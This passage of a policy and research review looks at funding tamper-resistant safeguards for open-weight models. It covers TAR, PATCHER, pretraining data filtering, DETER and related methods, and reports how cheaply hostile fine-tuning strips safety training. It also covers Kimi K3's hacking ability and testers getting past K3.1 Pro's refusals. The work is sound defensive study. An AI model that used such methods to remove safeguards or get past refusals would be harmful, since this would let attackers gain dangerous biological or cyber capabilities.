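People who hold this position also favour spending on society's defences. Software companies can fix flaws before attackers find them, firms that make DNA to order can check what customers are asking for, and public health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. These measures work whether the attacker used Kimi, a stolen closed model or a textbook, whereas a safeguard inside Kimi protects only against people who use Kimi. Closed models are months ahead of open ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which is neutral on open release, expects the threat of an AI takeover from open models to stay limited because the closed frontier remains about six months ahead.

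A critic can accept all five claims and still reject the conclusion, because another project may do more good for the same money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $50 million of work on defences would cut the $10 billion of expected harm by 2%. That work would prevent $200 million of expected harm, compared with $150 million for the training method at 30% adoption, and it wouldn't require any AI developer's cooperation.

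Few of these writers oppose research on safeguards. Özcan and colleagues want public and philanthropic money for it, and Amodei mentions it with approval. They disagree with its keenest supporters about how much priority it deserves, which determines whether a lab with a fixed safety budget should fund it.

The first reply is that good safeguards would make the restrictions unnecessary. In *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, Sophie Kim sets out what the American government could do if it decided that Chinese open models posed an unacceptable biological risk. Her ideal outcome is that safeguards become robust enough for the government to need none of these measures. *On Kimi K3* quotes Ball, who has long favoured open models, as saying that frontier releases are approaching the point where their national security implications are too severe, "absent a major technical safety breakthrough".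 For people who want strong open models to continue, that exception is a good reason to fund the research. A testing regime would also create demand for the research, because a developer whose model failed would have to scrap the release unless it could make the model pass.

One company's refusal can undermine release decisions just as it can undermine safeguards. If Meta withholds a model and Moonshot publishes an equally capable one, Meta has achieved little. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible, because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. But anyone who doubts that Moonshot would adopt a training method should doubt at least as much that it would agree not to publish, because not publishing would sacrifice far more of the company's goals.

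Society's defences do not have this weakness, which makes them the most serious alternative use for the money. How well they work depends heavily on the threat. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but Amodei points out that even the fastest vaccine programme takes years to protect a population against a new virus.

### The model is the wrong place for the safeguard

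Supporters of open release object for a different reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in March 2024 that safety is not a property of AI models. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, highlighted their comparison of an AI model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A request to find the flaws in a company's login page looks the same whether it comes from the company or an attacker. Whether the request is harmful depends on who is asking and what they do next, and the model may have no information about either.

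In *AI safety is not a model property*, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse must mainly sit outside models. They allow some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they say that training models to refuse is not useless. The Knight First Amendment Institute finds many of their criticisms compelling. It summarises the wider case against putting controls in the model as the argument that this can block productive uses while doing little to prevent harm.

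Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, presents the industry's version of this case. Meta, Mistral, Nvidia and EleutherAI signed it, as did OpenAI and Google, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, while open weights let a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign.

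Many supporters of openness also worry about who holds power over the technology. In June 2026, *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the American government and Anthropic had both just shown that they could restrict what others do with frontier models. It described businesses and countries hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the researcher Nathan Lambert called it untenable for the security of essential infrastructure to depend on one private company. He also thought that fears of misuse ignored the cost of running a very large model. He guessed that a model on the scale of Mythos would need about a hundred high-end chips, at about $10,000 a day, and that most people who could download it would lack those resources. He conceded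 that hacking might be the point where releasing a text model becomes morally grey.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, extends the argument to poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. Most other countries cannot train a large model, so downloading one is among the few ways they can have AI they control. If governments restrict access without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules. This would move the risk to places where oversight is weaker and the risk is harder to see.

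Gomes would put the main controls in the chips instead. One proposal, FlexHEG, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can verify how people use the chip. Gomes suggests starting with a signed record of every training run above a certain size, regular check-ins, and a requirement that the most capable models run only on verified hardware. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. The size threshold is a bigger problem for open weights, because a record of large training runs would miss small modifications that compromise a model's safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten examples and less than 20 cents were enough to do this, and criticises European guidelines because modifications that small fall below their threshold.

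Supporters of the openness view mainly dispute claim 1, because they also count the harms that closed models cause and the harms that open ones prevent. The invented example put the expected harm from open models at $10 billion without subtracting anything for the attacks they help to stop. A filter that made a model worse at hacking would also make it worse at defence, and if defenders lost more than attackers did, the method would do net harm.

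Much of this case does not apply to deep safety training, however, because Gomes and the letter's signatories mostly argue against limits on who may have a model. A developer that filters its training data still publishes the weights for anyone to download. EleutherAI signed the letter and worked on the leading demonstration of filtering for biology. The signatories also ask governments to invest in shared datasets and tools, which could easily include a published safety method.

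The complaint about legitimate users does apply, and it gets stronger as the method improves. A safeguard that a terrorist cannot remove will also keep out a vaccine laboratory, and there may be nobody who can easily grant the laboratory an exception.

The first reply to the openness view is that it relies too heavily on an analogy with software. Mowshowitz argues that most of the safety benefits of having many people inspect open-source code do not carry over to open weights. Programmers can read code and fix a faulty line, but they can't do that with a trillion numerical weights. Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus from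 widely available materials. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly, arguing that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that telling them apart takes judgement. The distinction matters more for open-weight models, since anyone running one can leave out whatever its developer built around it. Biology looks like a better candidate than hacking for protection in the weights, because fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous material.

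### What evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much freedom to give up for protection against an unlikely disaster. Much of the rest turns on questions of fact:

1. How much money and effort does it take to restore a capability that the best published methods have removed, and does the amount rise with the size of the model?
2. Have open-weight developers adopted any of these methods, and would they have done so without other people's research?
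3. What does a developer lose in money, time, capability and customers by adopting one, and what does it gain?
4. If only some developers adopt, how many attackers are stopped or delayed, and for how long?
5. Can closed labs do research here that nobody else would do as well, and would another use of their money prevent more harm?

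## What the published methods do and how well they hold

Most of the methods developers could adopt today work during pretraining, and researchers test nearly all of them in much the same way. They train a model with the safeguard, fine-tune it on text about the blocked subject, and record either how much knowledge of the subject returns or how much fine-tuning it takes to restore that knowledge fully. They measure the fine-tuning in steps or in tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads).

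The tests use stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. A model small enough for a research budget has few dangerous capabilities to remove, so researchers instead remove knowledge of medicine or general biology, or test models with exam questions on biology that is only loosely related to weapons. The largest language model in the experiments below has 8 billion weights, and the largest open-weight models have more than a hundred times as many.

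### Training against simulated tampering

An early method, TAR (short for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe a training loop that works roughly like this:

1. Apply an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, that fine-tuning would easily undo.
2. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps on the blocked subject.
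3. Work out how to change the original model so that an attacked copy would do worse at the subject.
4. Make that change, along with a second one that keeps the model's other abilities close to where they were.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat 750 times.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over different attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model is bad at the subject, L₂ is low when the model has kept its other abilities, and the two λs set how much each goal counts.

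The choice of L₁ mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded wrong predictions, the attacked copy performed very badly for its first few steps and then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty worked better because the attacked copy kept its predictions spread evenly over all possible next words for the whole simulated attack.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tests TAR on Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing scores 25%, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. With each of four other safeguards, the score went back up to between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few developers would accept, and some kinds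 of attack that differed from those simulated in training still succeeded.

TAR has done worse in other people's tests. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left it out of its comparisons because two earlier groups had found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency.

One possible reason is that TAR trains against short simulated attacks. Each update to the model requires a new attack, so long ones would take too much compute. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a successor, PATCHER, which runs one long attack, records how much it changed each weight, and reuses that record for many updates. The training rewards the model for answering safely both with and without the recorded changes to its weights.

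PATCHER protects refusals and does not try to remove knowledge. After hostile fine-tuning of a model with 1.5 billion weights, 18% of harmful requests on one benchmark succeeded with PATCHER, compared with 56% with ordinary safety training. With a different set of hostile training examples, the figures were 71% and 76%, so the protection depends heavily on which examples the attacker uses. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in these tests.

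Summarising the wider record, Casper and colleagues report that post-training defences hold for only around several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when people other than their inventors test them.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

The leading demonstration of pretraining data filtering is the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents passed this way, at almost no cost.
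2. A small classifier reads the documents that the blocklist caught and estimates whether each is really about the hazardous subject or just mentions, say, a pathogen. Documents above a threshold are left out.

They estimate that the classifier used only 0.83% of the computing power that went into training the model, because it reads only the text that the blocklist flags.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. For the main part of the training data, they dropped every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of documents. They used the classifier only in a milder version of the filter, to restore harmless documents to the final 50 billion tokens. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the precision of the hazardous-biology filter at 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

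O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology in the models they trained on filtered data. On the harder of their two tests of hazardous biology, these models did no better than chance. The researchers had to clean up the test questions first, because a model could score 46% on the public version just by picking the longest answer.

The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, the longest attack tested. That is more than ten times what the post-training defences in the same study withstood. It still isn't much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, since anyone able to run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand.

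When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the filtered subject, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of that subject. A company that customises a filtered model for its own business would therefore not undo the safeguard by accident. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, the main post-training defence, which trains a model so that text about a chosen subject scrambles its internal processing.

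Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract attached. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, and adding it to a filtered model gave better overall protection than either method alone. However, no combination held up against fine-tuning and helpful documents in the prompt when both were used together.

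It is hard to say how much this matters. Many models can now search the web for knowledge they lack. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone with a search tool could use it without the model. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a field would also be little help in researching it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

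Results also vary with how a developer filters training data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked for whole fields of science but failed for narrower topics. One study found the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss ineffective.

### Filtering words instead of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. If an article about farming contains one sentence about vaccines, a document filter has to either keep that sentence or remove the whole article. Anthropic researchers had published encouraging results with document filters in 2025, and Rathi, who works at Anthropic and Stanford, wanted to see whether filtering by token would do better.

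Rathi and Radford aimed to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. A classifier with 224 million weights marked each token as medical or not. They then tried two ways of handling the medical tokens. Masking lets the model read these tokens but doesn't train it to predict them, while removal replaces them with a blank marker so the model never sees them.

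Removal worked better. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as the filtered one. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was one seven-thousandth of what they had used, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. The model trained with removal scored around chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

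The figure of 7,000 describes how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, not how well it resists tampering. Restoring that knowledge is much easier than the figure might suggest. Rathi and Radford compared their models with one treated by RMU, a common unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of a subject. Restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

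One worry about filtering is that a model might need knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford briefly trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusing is easier when a model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily set different rules for two subjects it had filtered out.

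The filter's weak point is its labelling. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added more errors, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more tokens and training a larger model, but the model then gets somewhat worse at everything.

### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be cut out

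Shilov and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic or its fellowship programme, tried to get round the labelling problem. Their model reads everything, including the text on the unwanted subject, but stores most of what it learns about that subject in a small set of weights that the developer later deletes. Their experiment on biology in Wikipedia went as follows:

1. In every layer of the model, reserve a small part for biology. They used one of the 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 other units.
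2. When the model reads an article labelled as biology, let it change only the reserved weights.
3. Pick a tenth of the other articles at random. When the model reads one of these, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
4. On the remaining nine-tenths, which may contain some biology that the labels missed, train the whole model as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

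Labelling mistakes do less damage with this method than with a filter, because once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 1 million tokens of it.

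In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology, compared with 13 million after RMU. It also took 92 million after a strict filter that removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, and 85 million after a filter that removed only biology. The method's advantage over filtering is therefore mainly in what the model keeps. The model learned some medicine and chemistry that the strict filter would have removed, but ended up with less biology than under either filter. The method also slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the computing power.

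A single training run also yields two models, one with the sensitive knowledge and one without. An open-weight developer could publish the model without it and offer the other to vetted laboratories through its own service. This would partly answer the complaint that strong safeguards lock out vaccine researchers. But the Wikipedia model had only 254 million weights, and Shilov and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

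### Training the model away from a subject

Filtering teaches the model nothing about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents full of false biology, on the theory that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than an ignorant one. This didn't work, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because any text that resembled biology helped them guess.

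*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) did better with a simpler method, at least on small models. It filters the training data, then uses some of the discarded documents as negative examples. At regular intervals during pretraining, a training step makes the model worse at predicting those documents.

Pretraining works by repeated small corrections. For each batch of text, the developer computes the loss, ℓ, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token, and the gradient, ∇ℓ, which gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest. An ordinary step moves the weights θ the opposite way:

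θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(θ; ordinary text)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. A suppression step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss:

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(θ; medical text)

The number c sets how strong the suppression is. These rules are simplified, because real training software also smooths the gradient over many steps before it applies it. In the main experiments Glarou and Jaggi did the following:

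1. Rank all documents by medical content and drop the top ones until 20% of the tokens are gone.
2. Set aside the most medical of these, amounting to 5% of all tokens, as negative examples.
3. Pretrain on the remaining 80%. After every 50 ordinary steps, take one suppression step on the negative examples, with c between 3 and 5.

Adding one suppression step for every 50 ordinary training steps increases computation by about 2%. It also takes more memory, because the software must keep a separate running record of past gradients for the suppression steps. When Glarou and Jaggi had both kinds of step share one record, the suppression looked far stronger at the end of training, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of hostile fine-tuning, and the model became much worse at biology.

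Researchers already knew that raising the loss in this way tends to wreck a finished model, but during pretraining the ordinary training steps in between seem to repair most of the damage. Glarou and Jaggi tried six more elaborate objectives on their smallest model, and raising the loss gave the best trade-off.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

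| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

At the largest size, DETER harmed biology performance slightly more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did. Predictions on general text hardly changed. Glarou and Jaggi could increase resistance by starting the suppression later in pretraining, but this harmed biology performance more.

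The twentyfold gain is still small in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. Every model in the study reached the unfiltered level during Glarou and Jaggi's attacks. When they fine-tuned the two largest models well past that point and tested them on medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering to the end but lost its lead over token filtering. The twentyfold figure applies to predicting medical text, and the benefit looks smaller for answering medical questions. Each model also comes from a single pretraining run.

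Raw token counts from different studies cannot be compared. Document filtering was undone after 0.10 million tokens here and after 85 million or more in the Wikipedia experiment, because the two used different models, subjects and criteria for when filtering counted as undone. Ratios between methods within a study should be more reliable, but they vary too. Token removal took between eight and nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering in Rathi and Radford's tests, but only about twice as many when Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison on a smaller model with their own classifier. Nobody has yet compared all of these methods on one large model. Glarou and Jaggi list TAR and Shilov and colleagues' method among the comparisons still to make, and they have not yet tried adding suppression to token filtering, which might well be the strongest combination.

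### Whether the protection grows with the model

Open-weight developers release models far larger than any of these, so the trend with size matters more than the result at any one size. Part of the trend is encouraging, because filtering leaves a wider gap in a large model than in a small one. Rathi and Radford found this for medicine, and an October 2026 study found it in a quite different kind of model.

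Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights, and were trained with and without viral proteins in the data. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and somebody could misuse the models to help design a pathogen.

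Mutation prediction is scored by its correlation with laboratory results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The filter limited improvement on viral proteins with little effect on other proteins, which is what a developer would want.

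But the damage was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the largest filtered model's loss in predicting viral sequences. They were also the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering had hurt the prediction of mutations. A developer that checked only the average might wrongly conclude that filtering had removed the model's knowledge of viruses in general, when it had mostly removed knowledge of retroviruses.

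Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $100, even for the largest model.

The evidence on whether that effort grows with model size is mixed. It grew for the protein models, both in total computing power and as a share of pretraining. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share fell as models grew. Part of the difference arises because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, which makes any given amount of fine-tuning a smaller share of the whole, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. In Glarou and Jaggi's table, undoing document filtering takes no more tokens in the largest model than in the smallest, although each token takes about nine times as much computing power to process. Only DETER shows a steep rise in the number of tokens, and that trend is based on four sizes, the last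 with slightly different settings.

Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering might become more effective as models grow, then less effective past some size, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion weights.

### Making good behaviour last

Much less is known about how to make good dispositions survive later changes. The method that works best for knowledge doesn't seem to work for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 in which models trained on less toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour after safety training. They also tested some of those models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning.

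They suspect that the difference lies in how a model learns each thing. A fact about virology is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a harmful request, takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. It may even need to see bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. This is a hypothesis, but Casper and colleagues also conclude in their review that the effects of filtering last for whole fields of knowledge but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity.

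If removing text from the pretraining data does not work, a developer might add safety training to pretraining instead. Korbak and colleagues built human preferences into pretraining in 2023, and Glarou and Jaggi took their results to suggest that safety training can do more at that stage than in later fine-tuning. In 2026, Sam and colleagues studied when in pretraining to begin such training and, according to Glarou and Jaggi, found that starting earlier generally made the behaviour more robust to later fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi found the reverse for suppressing medical knowledge, where late starts gave the most resistance, so the best timing for instilling safe behaviour may not be the best for suppressing knowledge.

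Other researchers, including Tice and colleagues in 2026, have studied what models read about AI. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI betrays its makers may learn to expect AIs, including itself, to do the same. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment", and one proposed remedy is to filter some of these stories out of the training data. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to this kind of filtering, but they tested only the removal of knowledge.

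The clearest numbers on lasting behaviour are about refusals, and they come from methods applied after pretraining. PATCHER's protection ranged from strong to slight depending on the hostile examples. With TAR, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. That is a small gain, and TAR also made the model noticeably worse at conversation.

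Dispositions such as honesty are also harder to measure than knowledge. A virology exam has right answers, and an attack has fully succeeded when the filtered model scores as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. No agreed score marks the point at which honesty has been removed. Researchers could run a more modest test by fine-tuning a model on ordinary business documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia, and checking whether it still behaves as well as before. This would be useful to the many companies that customise open-weight models.

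## What open-weight developers have adopted so far

The argument for funding depends on open-weight developers using what others publish. The evidence on whether they do comes mainly from one 2025 survey of developers' own documents and a few releases and policies from 2026. Some developers have started to limit or test their models before releasing the weights, but there is much less evidence that they got the idea from research on deep safety training.

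### What developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues examined developers' technical reports and model cards. They used download counts from Hugging Face on 15 October 2025 to find the ten most downloaded organisations that had released a general-purpose model that year, then took each organisation's most downloaded model. They looked for five kinds of safeguard and noted whether the developer had written nothing about each, a few sentences, a paragraph, or a whole section or paper. The table gives the results for two of the five safeguards.

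| Model | Developer | Choosing training data for safety | Testing what tampering can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Nothing | Nothing |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | Nothing |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | Nothing |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Section | Nothing |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | Nothing |
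| EXAONE Deep | LG | Nothing | Nothing |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML | Nothing | Nothing |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Nothing | Nothing |

None of the ten developers mentioned the other three safeguards: tamper-resistant training, releasing a model in stages, and techniques for tracing copies and modified versions of a model.

Six of the ten developers wrote something about choosing training data for safety, but probably fewer filter dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data. Casper and colleagues note that some of the six describe safety fine-tuning late in training. They also recorded only how much each developer had written and did not judge its substance, so a sentence about dropping pornographic websites could count as much as one about virology. They say developers commonly drop websites known for adult or toxic content but have no standard way of doing it.

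Five of the six developers that mention filtering are large American companies, and the sixth is Alibaba. DeepSeek and Z.ai, which now publish some of the strongest open-weight models, had written nothing about any of the five safeguards. Moonshot and Meta were not in the sample. If developers were weighted by the harm their models could do, the adoption rate would probably be well below six in ten, even generously assuming that every mention describes a real filter.

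Casper and colleagues also looked at six image and video models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. The developers of two, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, had written a few sentences about choosing data for safety. The developers of the other four had written nothing about any of the five safeguards, although open models already do their most visible damage through abusive imagery.

Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" does not mean "not implemented". They suggest the gaps may exist because developers don't use these techniques, use them without documenting them, or are waiting for techniques that work.

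The third explanation is well supported for 2025. The published methods for hardening a finished model either failed under modest attacks or damaged the model, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering results only in August, after most of the ten models had been released. The survey is therefore weak evidence that developers reject good methods, since almost none were available to them.

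The survey is more useful as a baseline. According to TechNode, Alibaba released open weights for a smaller Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December 2026. Repeating the survey on Qwen4-35B-A3B, GLM-5.3, Gemma 4, Muse Spark Open and the latest Nemotron would take little effort and would help show whether pretraining filters have spread since the research came out.

### An attack on gpt-oss by its own developer

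OpenAI was the only developer in the survey to report tampering tests. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They then tested these copies and other companies' models for dangerous capabilities.

The retrained copies did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its threshold for "High" risk in both areas. They were at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

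Malicious fine-tuning estimates how dangerous a model would be if somebody modified it, but it doesn't make the model harder to modify. A developer needs this estimate more than any other before an open release, because an attacker can do the same fine-tuning a week later. Developers can also use malicious fine-tuning to test whether a safeguard works. Wallace and colleagues offered their method as guidance for other companies.

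OpenAI also filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss. According to the model card, the company reused a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model. This is the clearest example of a pretraining safeguard passing from a closed model to an open one, though the transfer took place within a single company.

One implementation of data filtering seems to have been ineffective on gpt-oss, according to Casper and colleagues, who cite a study by Wallace and colleagues. That result is hard to reconcile with *Deep Ignorance*, in which filtering left a much smaller model with almost no knowledge of hazardous biology. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, but say precise comparisons are difficult because model cards often omit how much data developers removed and how much computing power they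 used for filtering.

The difference matters for the funding argument. If the cause was a poor filter, even one of the richest labs would have benefited from a better published one. If filters work less well on very large models, as Rathi and Radford think possible, researchers would need far more computing power to develop something useful.

### Hacking data and the two Kimi releases

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by the British and American government testing centres on 23 July, reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or attack a network. The assessment came before the planned release of the weights, so K3 made these attempts with Moonshot's safeguards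 still in place.

K3 was good at cyberattacks, but well short of the best closed models. It scored 32% on a test of writing exploits for the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while GLM-5.2 scored 24%. It didn't gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in.

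The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards on the American closed models to measure what those models could do. The scores therefore compare capabilities and don't show how K3's refusals compare with those of the closed models as customers use them, with those safeguards on.

Moonshot then published K3's weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Three months later, it took a different approach with K3.1 Pro and removed material related to cyberattacks from the training, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do.

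Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws. The earlier K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the version that Moonshot released solved 81%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, which also has open weights, solved 85.7%.

The cut therefore doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That is a small obstacle for an attacker who has several flaws to choose from or can try again. The main effect was that K3.1 Pro came second to DeepSeek's model on this test, which it would otherwise have beaten. This fits Moonshot's stated aim quite well, but the aim is modest, since meeting it keeps the new model from making matters worse without improving them.

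Moonshot does not seem to have filtered the pretraining data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", with much more computing power spent on post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, also takes the two models to share the same base. If so, K3.1 Pro inherited whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining, and anyone could already download K3. Unless Moonshot also repeated part of the pretraining, which its description does not suggest, it can only have removed the hacking material from later training.

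The cut is therefore a different safeguard from the pretraining filter in *Deep Ignorance*. An attacker who wants the missing skill back only has to supply some of the practice that Moonshot left out, rather than teach the subject from scratch. The most useful measurement would be how much fine-tuning it takes to get from 81% back to 90.5%, but none of Moonshot's four scores measures this. Testers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, later got past K3.1 Pro's refusals.

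The scores do provide some evidence on whether filtering can work for hacking. With the cyberattack material removed, further training still raised the score from 33.3% to 81%, more than four fifths of the rise Moonshot AI got when it left that material in. Moonshot says the training covered hundreds of subjects and included a lot of coding. The result is what one would expect if Mowshowitz is right that hacking and general coding are largely the same skill, and it suggests that filtering out hacking material alone will never remove much of the skill, although the filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material.

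The release is more encouraging as evidence about Moonshot's willingness. The company trained a stronger version, measured how much stronger it was, and published the weaker one. Maier calls Moonshot's account of this decision frank and unusual for a model launch. The released model still scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so Moonshot did not have to give up a competitive product.

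### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

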